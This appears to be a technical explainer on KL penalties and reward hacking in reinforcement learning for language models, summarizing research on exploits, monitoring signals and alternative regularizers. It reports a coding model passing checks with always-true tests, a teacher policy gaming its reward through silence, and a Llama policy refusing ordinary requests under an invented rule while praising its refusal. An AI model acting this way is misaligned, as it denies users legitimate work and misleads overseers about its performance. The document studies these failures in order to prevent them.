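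In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the model could exploit the reward by submitting a wrong solution along with a test function that always passes. Without regularization, it did this in up to 49.8% of its responses. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit but left accuracy within 3 points of its level before reinforcement learning. The paper's own regularizer suppressed the exploit and kept the accuracy gains.

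Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also found that larger coefficients kept KL low but reduced exploration. Their alternative concerns the sign of each update. GRPO-style training makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. If the reward model wrongly scores a bad response above the average, training reinforces it.

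Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how small a change to the reward model's final layer would move a response to the other side. This quantity, which they call a radius, is

radius = |score − group average| / distance from the group's average representation.

The representation is the list of numbers that the reward model computes from a response just before scoring it. A small radius means the score is close to the average or the response is unusual for its group, so the score's sign is less reliable. The trainer multiplies each response's update by 1 − ε/radius, which shrinks the less reliable updates and reverses those with a radius below ε. The researchers set ε so that a chosen fraction of each batch falls below it.

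The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, a proxy of the same size and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The ordinary runs used Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty at β = 0.01, the best of six values from 0 to 0.2. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

| Method | End of training | Best point during training |
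|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 15.7% | not applicable |
| Dr. GRPO, β = 0.01 | 21.0% | 55.8% |
| SignCert-PO, β = 0.01 | 60.0% | 62.1% |

The final results differ by 39 points, mostly because the ordinary run collapsed late in training. Stopping that run at its best point would have recovered about 35 points. SignCert-PO was still 6 points better when each method was at its best, so avoiding the collapse doesn't account for all of its advantage. It also doesn't require the developer to find the right moment to stop, although the researchers used the gold model to choose its settings.

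SignCert-PO's advantage disappeared with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, where it ended at 66.0% and the ordinary method at 66.9%. Gold reward also collapsed with both methods at β = 0.001, so SignCert-PO still needed a large enough KL penalty.

### Distance and direction

Ono and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves, while their method controls which direction it moves. If an honest improvement and an exploit are equally rare in the reference, the penalty for adopting either is the same. Only the reward distinguishes them, and a flawed reward may score the exploit higher. Gradient regularization, which Ackermann and colleagues tested, also affects the direction of movement.

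The penalty can even preserve an exploit that training would otherwise remove. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) showed this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Each problem had 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the model's exact probabilities. A faulty checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems.

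When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training without a penalty reduced that share by about 10 percentage points, and the model reached 97.8% accuracy. With β = 0.3, the share returned to its original level and accuracy was only 82.1%.

Because its weights were shared across problems, the unpenalized policy stopped giving a wrong answer that earned full reward. The checker accepted each such answer on only one problem, and the answer earned nothing on the other 63. When the model gave the answer on those 63 problems, training made it less likely there and also on the one problem where it was accepted. To check this explanation, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems where the checker accepted a given wrong answer then no longer affected how common that answer became.

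With a penalty, the best policy instead keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers, whether they are right or wrong. About 13% of accepted answers would therefore stay wrong no matter how small β was, and accuracy could not exceed about 87%. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that once penalized training is near its optimum, making bad outputs rarer lowers the average reward after the penalty.

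A KL penalty can help when an exploit works on every problem. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, GRPO without a penalty raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong by 66 percentage points. Returning to the reference's mix of right and wrong accepted answers would then be a large improvement. Li and colleagues conclude that "KL is not a free defense", since it helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

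These results come from a very small model with planted exploits, and they depend on the learning rate. At the two highest rates, even the wrong answers that worked on only one problem became more common. But the condition that Li and colleagues give for the penalty to help follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the size of the model. A reference trained on careful demonstrations usually meets this condition, because the writers rarely show exploits. The condition is less likely to be met if the demonstrations came from a model that sometimes cheated, or if the reference makes common mistakes that the checker accepts.

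### What the penalty still offers

A developer can use a KL penalty without knowing how the reward is flawed. Fixing a faulty test requires finding the fault first, and SignCert-PO requires access to the reward model's internal representations. The penalty also helps keep text fluent and training stable.

KL also limits how much a reward model's errors can matter. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply a standard inequality to the error h(y), the absolute difference between a response's proxy reward and its true reward. For any positive number λ,

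average h under the policy ≤ (KL + ln E[exp(λ · h)]) / λ,

where E is an average over the reference's responses. The term with E stays fixed during training, so a small KL guarantees a small average error if large errors are rare enough in the reference.

If an exploit appears in one of every thousand reference responses to a prompt, the definition of KL implies that a policy within 0.1 nats of the reference on that prompt can use the exploit at most about 4% of the time. At 1 nat the limit is about 22%, and at 6.9 nats the policy can use the exploit every time. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, gold reward peaked at KL values between about 27 and 45 nats, depending on the method. In the Pythia experiment by Ono and colleagues, the ordinary run peaked at around 100. At such distances, the limit allows a policy to use even an extremely rare exploit in every response. The guarantee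 is therefore useful mainly for small adjustments to a reference that is already good.

A penalty also gives the developer more time to inspect the policy. Without one, a run may pass its best point quickly, and the developer has to save a checkpoint near it. A suitable coefficient can make the policy settle near that point, so the developer has more checkpoints of similar quality to test, and choosing a slightly late one does less harm. A coefficient that is too small only delays the decline.

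### Repairing the reward

Wang and colleagues argue that keeping a policy near a reference can be useful, but that it suppresses potentially valuable improvement and obscures the question of what training should optimize. In their view, improving the reward addresses the right problem, although it usually requires more data, more models or extra training stages.

Their own method changes the reward without collecting new preferences. It considers every reward function within a certain distance of the learned one. For each, it calculates the policy's regret, which is how much less reward the policy earns than the best policy for that function. It then minimizes the worst regret. In practice this adds a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy still rarely gives, so the policy spreads its probability over several good candidates. KL affects only the size of the bonus, which grows as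 the policy moves away from the reference.

With a half-billion-parameter Qwen policy, this method reached a peak gold gain of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more pessimistic method, which maximizes worst-case reward instead of minimizing worst-case regret, reached 0.79. These runs used no KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method would outperform a KL penalty with a well-chosen coefficient.

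A more direct fix is to correct the reward during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model read samples from the training run at intervals and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. A judge then applies the penalties to every new response. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while the corrected reward allowed longer training and better results. The method still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits the method had found.

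Retraining the reward model on the policy's recent responses can also recover much of the lost quality. In Ono and colleagues' Pythia summarization experiment, this raised the ordinary method's final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, close to the 60.0% for SignCert-PO. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%. The results with retraining come from one seed, so the small differences among the last three figures may be noise.

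Fixing some checker errors improves accuracy much more than fixing others. Li and colleagues compared two fixes to a checker that each removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. One removed a single wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removed a different wrong answer for each problem. Accuracy was higher with the first fix, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 points at another. Developers should therefore start with the accepted errors that the model makes on many prompts.

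The penalty is still useful after the reward is repaired, because a repair fixes only known flaws and doesn't protect authored behavior that the reward doesn't score. But if a policy keeps exploiting a known flaw, fixing the reward is usually better than raising β, which also holds back real improvement.

### Signs of exploitation in training curves

The clearest sign of reward exploitation is a gold reward that falls while the proxy reward rises. A gap between the two is not enough to show exploitation. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the GRPO policy was at its best when the proxy reward had risen by 2.80 and the gold reward by only 1.27.

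Gao and colleagues show how such a gap can arise without harmful exploitation. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, training favors responses that are good and responses that the noise happens to favor. When both parts follow normal distributions, each point of proxy reward brings an expected gold gain of

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, the gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy but never falls. A sustained fall therefore means the proxy's errors are not just this simple kind of noise.

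Plotting both rewards against KL as well as training steps makes it easier to compare runs with different coefficients. These plots are less reliable for comparing algorithms. Gao and colleagues found that choosing the best of several samples produced gains, and later losses, at a much lower KL than reinforcement learning did.

The developer can sample pairs of responses from the current policy and check how often the proxy and gold models rank the same one higher. In the experiments by Ono and colleagues, agreement fell toward 50%, the level of random guessing, as KL grew under the ordinary method. SignCert-PO kept it at around 60%. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Falling agreement may give an earlier warning than falling gold reward, because it shows that the proxy is getting worse at ranking the responses it will score next. A developer without a gold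 model can use human raters instead.

**Gradient size.** Trainers usually log the gradient's size, and measuring it requires no gold model. Ackermann and colleagues found that smaller gradients correlated with higher reward model accuracy. Many other things can make gradients grow, so an increase is only a reason to look more closely.

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues with reasoning judges, the policies' gold scores improved slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose rapidly. The Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a 350-word essay on habits for success, invent a rule that prohibited them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave these responses high scores, so in this case the training reward and the gold score rose together. The policy also beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard,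 a popular benchmark, as judged by GPT-4.1.

A second language model is therefore not always an independent check. Counting refusals of harmless requests or reading a few samples would have revealed the problem at once. This is another reason to measure adherence to authored behavior during training, even when the immediate concern is reward exploitation.

Baldo and colleagues found that without their penalties, habits that the reward model scored highly spread to most responses, and even to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. A developer can watch for this by tracking response length and the most common openings, phrases and formats. If one pattern climbs from a few percent of responses to a majority, someone should read those responses and decide whether the pattern is useful.

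When an automatic checker provides the reward, the training curve may look normal even if the model is exploiting the checker. Li and colleagues compared two fixes, and the checker's reward ended at 0.973 or higher in every case, even where accuracy differed by 38 points. To detect exploitation, the developer needs a stricter test that training never uses, such as hidden test cases for code or a manual check of the reasoning behind correct answers.

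Once there is good evidence of exploitation, the developer should return to a checkpoint saved before it spread, fix the reward, and resume training. Raising β and continuing from the latest checkpoint is less reliable, and resetting the reference at that point would make matters worse.

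## Misbehavior that stays close to the reference

A small KL divergence from the SFT model is weak evidence that authored behavior has survived, though developers often read it as a sign that it has. An average can hide the loss of a less common behavior or a severe problem on a few prompts. The reference also only approximates the people who wrote the demonstrations, so a policy can stay near it while doing things those people would never do.

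### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrators

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) distinguish the demonstrators from the reference, an imitator trained on their conduct. Training the imitator makes KL(demonstrators || imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy || imitator) small. But the developer cares about KL(policy || demonstrators), which can still be infinite.

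An example with a single yes-or-no act shows this. Suppose the demonstrators never do it and the imitator does it 1% of the time. KL(demonstrators || imitator) is then only 0.01 nats. A policy that also does it 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrators. If the demonstrators would do it once in a million times, the policy's divergence from them is finite, but its divergence from the imitator can still be misleadingly small. A policy that does it half the time is 1.6 nats from the imitator and 6.2 nats from the demonstrators.

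That extra 1% may be a reasonable estimate from limited data rather than a training failure. If an observer initially treats every rate of an act as equally plausible, then sees demonstrators decline to do it 20 times out of 20, the observer should estimate a 1 in 22 chance that they will do it next time. A set of 13,000 demonstrations may contain only 20 that resemble a given situation, or none.

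### Why more demonstrations may not help

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all computer programs that could have produced the data. A program of L bits starts with weight 2^−L, which favors simple explanations, and it loses weight when it predicts badly.

The theorem concerns an event that has never happened before. Once it happens, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward and whose total KL from the imitator, over all its later actions, is at most about

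0.69 × (bits needed to specify the reward, the event and a reward target, plus a small constant).

The factor 0.69 is ln 2, which converts bits to nats. The bound is the same however careful the demonstrators were.

The proof pairs each program in the imitator's mixture with a second version that behaves identically until the event, then searches for a policy that meets the reward target and follows it. If the additions take Δ bits, the second version starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. The two make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data cannot change the ratio of their weights. Summed over all programs, the versions that predict the switch to reward-seeking therefore hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the switching policy gives it, so the divergence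 cannot exceed Δ · ln 2. With Δ = 30, the bound is about 21 nats, however many steps the policy then takes.

More demonstrations help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues show that this number falls extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A policy can also copy the imitator with no KL penalty until such an event occurs, then use its whole KL budget at once.

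Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and the theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. The theorem also assumes one continuous lifetime. A chatbot that answers short, separate prompts would incur the KL penalty for the switch in every conversation, so the argument applies most directly to agents on long tasks.

Replacing KL with another measure of distance could make things worse. Cohen and colleagues show that if a developer limits total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability, the best policy makes only reward-maximizing actions more likely, even when the reference matches the demonstrators perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out anything to which the reference gives zero probability.

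### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model without instruction training, played the student and was also the teacher's reference model. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave a reward between 0 and 1, and the episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The researchers could not find a constant KL coefficient that worked, so they built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget per episode. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

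With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5), and the short exchanges left room for more of these rewards. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the spacing change or for reliably getting empty replies, but the policy used nearly all of it moving in that direction.

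GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the policy named first, with 95% margins of error.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

Most of the KL penalty came from the first few replies. After several silent replies, the reference gives further silence a high probability, so continuing adds almost nothing to the penalty. In an invented example, the reference gives the first silent reply a probability of one in a thousand, the second 20%, the third 70% and each later one 98%.

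| Silent replies in a row | Total KL from the reference (nats) | KL per reply (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 9.8 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 10.8 | 0.11 |

A real teacher might be just as unlikely to stay silent the fiftieth time as the first, in which case the divergence from that teacher would be about 345 nats after 50 replies.

When the researchers doubled the episode length but kept the same total KL budget, silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with a budget of 20. The KL per token halved, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have thought the longer runs were safer.

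The budget also suggests that the policies had moved further from real conversations than from Mixtral. If a policy always shows some behavior and stays within 10 nats of a distribution, that distribution must show the behavior at least once in about 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence.

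The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch to simple behavior with little KL penalty. It does not show that the highest-reward policies are usually simple, which the theorem requires. Mixtral was also a general text model. If the reference were an SFT model trained on many conversations with attentive teachers, the penalty for the first silence would probably be larger. The penalty for the fiftieth might still be very small, unless the demonstrations included teachers who recovered from a silence.

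### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of reference, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps every explanation of the demonstrators' behavior that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a human for help. Here is an invented case with three plausible explanations:

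| | Act A | Act B | Act C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 70% | 28% | 2% | – |
| Explanation 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Explanation 3 | 75% | 24% | 1% | – |
| Ordinary average | 68% | 31% | 1% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 24% | 0% | 16% |

An ordinary imitator gives act C a 1% probability, which reward training can amplify, while the pessimistic imitator gives it zero. If any of the plausible explanations matches the demonstrators, the pessimistic imitator never gives an act a higher probability than they do. The policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrators, so a limit on KL from the imitator also limits KL from the demonstrators. Requests for help become rare over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities stays finite.

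No one yet knows how to build this at the scale of a language model. The exact version has to weigh all possible programs. An ensemble of separately trained networks is the obvious substitute, but networks trained on the same demonstrations may share the same mistakes. Where errors could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. Long responses are also a problem, because if disagreement leaves a 1% chance of asking for help at each token, only about 0.7% of 500-token responses would finish without a request. The method also limits how far a policy can improve on its demonstrators.

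*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related, already practical algorithm that takes several models and either produces a sample or abstains. Its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which those are. However, the safe models have to overlap enough in what they produce. The experiments covered synthetic distributions and image generation, not reference models for reinforcement learning.

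### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A policy can also exploit a reward at low KL when the reference perfectly copies the demonstrators. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as a response's true value plus an error, and show that whether this happens depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially with its size in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

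Suppose ordinary responses score about 0 and, for any large score s, the reference produces some worthless response that scores s with probability 1/s³. The policy produces one such response with probability 10/s and otherwise copies the reference. Its average proxy reward rises by 10 in every row of the table.

| Score of the exploit | Probability in the reference | Probability in the policy | KL (nats) | Rényi divergence, order 2 (nats) |
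|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | One in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | One in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

The KL shrinks toward zero because the policy needs the exploit less and less often, and the exploit's rarity under the reference affects the KL only through a logarithm. If the reference instead gave the exploit a light-tailed probability of e^−s, the KL would stay close to 10 nats in every row.

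Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward distribution, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily low KL. If the high rewards come from errors in the reward, the policy may be no better than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the third row of the table, 999 of every 1,000 responses keep the authored behavior, but training has improved nothing, and one response in 1,000 is an extreme exploit.

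A fixed coefficient would probably not leave the policy there. Using the 10,000-point exploit every time adds only 27.6 nats of KL, so at β = 1 the policy gains far more reward than it loses to the penalty by using the exploit more often, and the large KL would reveal the exploit. Kwa and colleagues likewise expect both reward and KL to grow in most such runs. They are more worried about a cap on KL, or a controller that aims for a fixed value. A policy at its KL limit can still raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme while using them less often or letting its other responses get worse.

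Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

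That is reassuring only about ordinary text, which reward training does not keep sampling. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with arbitrary token sequences, which can be nonsense and still score well. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model rose at first, then fell. They saw the same rise and fall in an ordinary chat setup after artificially stretching the proxy's scores to create heavy tails.

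Their remedy is to penalize a Rényi divergence instead. KL is the policy's average log probability ratio, whereas the order-2 Rényi divergence is the log of the average ratio, so a single huge ratio dominates the Rényi divergence. In the table above, the order-2 divergence rises as the exploit becomes more extreme. It also gives a much tighter guarantee. If the reference uses an exploit once in a million responses, a policy within 1 nat of the reference can use it in up to about 9.5% of responses under KL, but in at most 0.17% under the order-2 Rényi divergence.

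In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the independent score leveled off under Rényi penalties instead of collapsing. But all the runs used a coefficient of 1, and Rényi divergences of order above 1 are never smaller than KL, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

Heavy-tailed errors cannot fully explain reward exploitation. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under optimization, but Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed errors are harmless in the long run if they are independent of a response's true value and that value has no upper limit. They suspect that real errors are not independent. A reward model could, for example, score excellent responses exactly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores would go to mediocre responses.

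Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out catastrophic Goodhart but not ordinary exploitation, and it can distort tasks where extreme outcomes matter, such as trading shares. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* studies checkers that give only 0 or 1 and shows that the reward can still rise while correctness falls. It also proves that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without risking correct ones, because the record would be the same if those wrong answers were right. A KL penalty uses only the policy, the reference and the reward, so it has the same limitation.

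### References that are overconfident away from their data

The pessimistic imitator addresses references that leave too much probability on unwanted acts. Real networks can have the opposite fault. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference is a neural network that predicts a mean action and a variance around it. The variance should grow in situations far from the demonstrations, where the network has little data to learn from, but in their tests it shrank to almost nothing.

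For such references, the part of the KL that comes from a difference in mean actions is

(difference in means)² / (2 · variance).

A difference of 0.3 between the policy's mean and the reference's contributes 4.5 nats to the KL divergence if the reference's standard deviation is 0.1, and 450 nats if it is 0.01. The penalty's gradient is also proportional to 1/variance. The penalty is therefore largest where the reference's predictions are worst.

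Rudner and colleagues changed only the reference's variance, keeping its mean actions fixed at a level that earned 60% of the best performance. As the variance fell, the KL and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns stalled or collapsed. They tried the usual remedies of rewarding entropy while fitting the reference, averaging an ensemble of networks and setting a minimum variance, but these did not solve the problem.

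A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, did work as the reference. With 25 demonstrations of a robot hand opening a door, it led to a 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions, while the best earlier method needed four times as many. In a separate test, all the references had the same mean actions and differed only in variance. Policies trained with the neural networks' variances succeeded at most 20% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the Gaussian process. On one walking task, a single demonstration worked as well as 15. The Gaussian process adds a modest amount of training time for small datasets and more for larger ones. With 15,000 data points, each stage of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

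Nobody has shown the same collapse in the SFT models that developers use as references, and a language model chooses among tokens instead of predicting a mean and a variance. But Aphale and Liu found that heavy SFT lowers entropy, and on a prompt unlike any demonstration, an SFT model may give nearly all its probability to one familiar-sounding answer. The penalty would then keep the policy close to that answer even if the demonstration writers would not have approved of it.

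Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, describe a similar problem in language models. The penalty has no upper limit when the reference gives a token almost no probability, so it can block useful new reasoning. In their runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO with a KL penalty reached 51% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 61% without one. The penalty kept accuracy on a test of truthfulness at 48%, while the run without it fell to 35% and became much less well calibrated. Their method replaces the reference in the log ratio with a blend,

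α · policy + (1 − α) · reference,

which caps the ratio at 1/α. They report accuracy close to the run without a penalty and calibration close to the base model's. For authored behavior the cap has a price. At α = 0.8, no token can cost more than about 0.22 nats, while a token that the policy always uses and the reference uses once in a million times would ordinarily cost 13.8.

The Gaussian process involves a similar compromise. It loosens the penalty in unfamiliar situations, which helps a robot explore, but Cohen and colleagues want the policy to be cautious in those situations. A looser reference is useful when mistakes in unfamiliar situations do little harm and the reward is accurate. For refusals or other conduct that the reward does not score, it is safer to write demonstrations for the unfamiliar prompts or have the model ask for help.

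### Checks beyond average KL

A developer should log the total KL from the original SFT model, the highest KL on any prompt, and the largest log ratio at any single token. A high peak followed by many low values may mark a switch in behavior like the teacher's silence. The developer can test for a switch by placing a late reply from the policy after a conversation written by the SFT model and measuring the reply's log ratio again. In the invented example, a silent reply with a log ratio of 0.02 nats in its own conversation would have a log ratio of about 6.9 nats in an ordinary one. Logging KL(reference || policy) as well can reveal behavior the policy has discarded, as it did in the *ARMOR* experiments.

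Developers should test both the SFT model and the policy on prompts unlike the demonstrations, including interruptions such as an empty message or a failed command. If both give similar bad answers, the reference is at fault and a larger β will only preserve the problem. If only the policy's answers are bad, a larger β may help.

Someone also has to read the samples. Random samples often miss rare behavior, so it is more efficient to save every response generated in training and read those with the highest rewards and the largest log ratios, which are most likely to contain extreme exploits. Reviewers should read the model's answers and actions as well as its reasoning, because a KL penalty on reasoning text can make that text a less faithful account of what the model does, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in June 2026.
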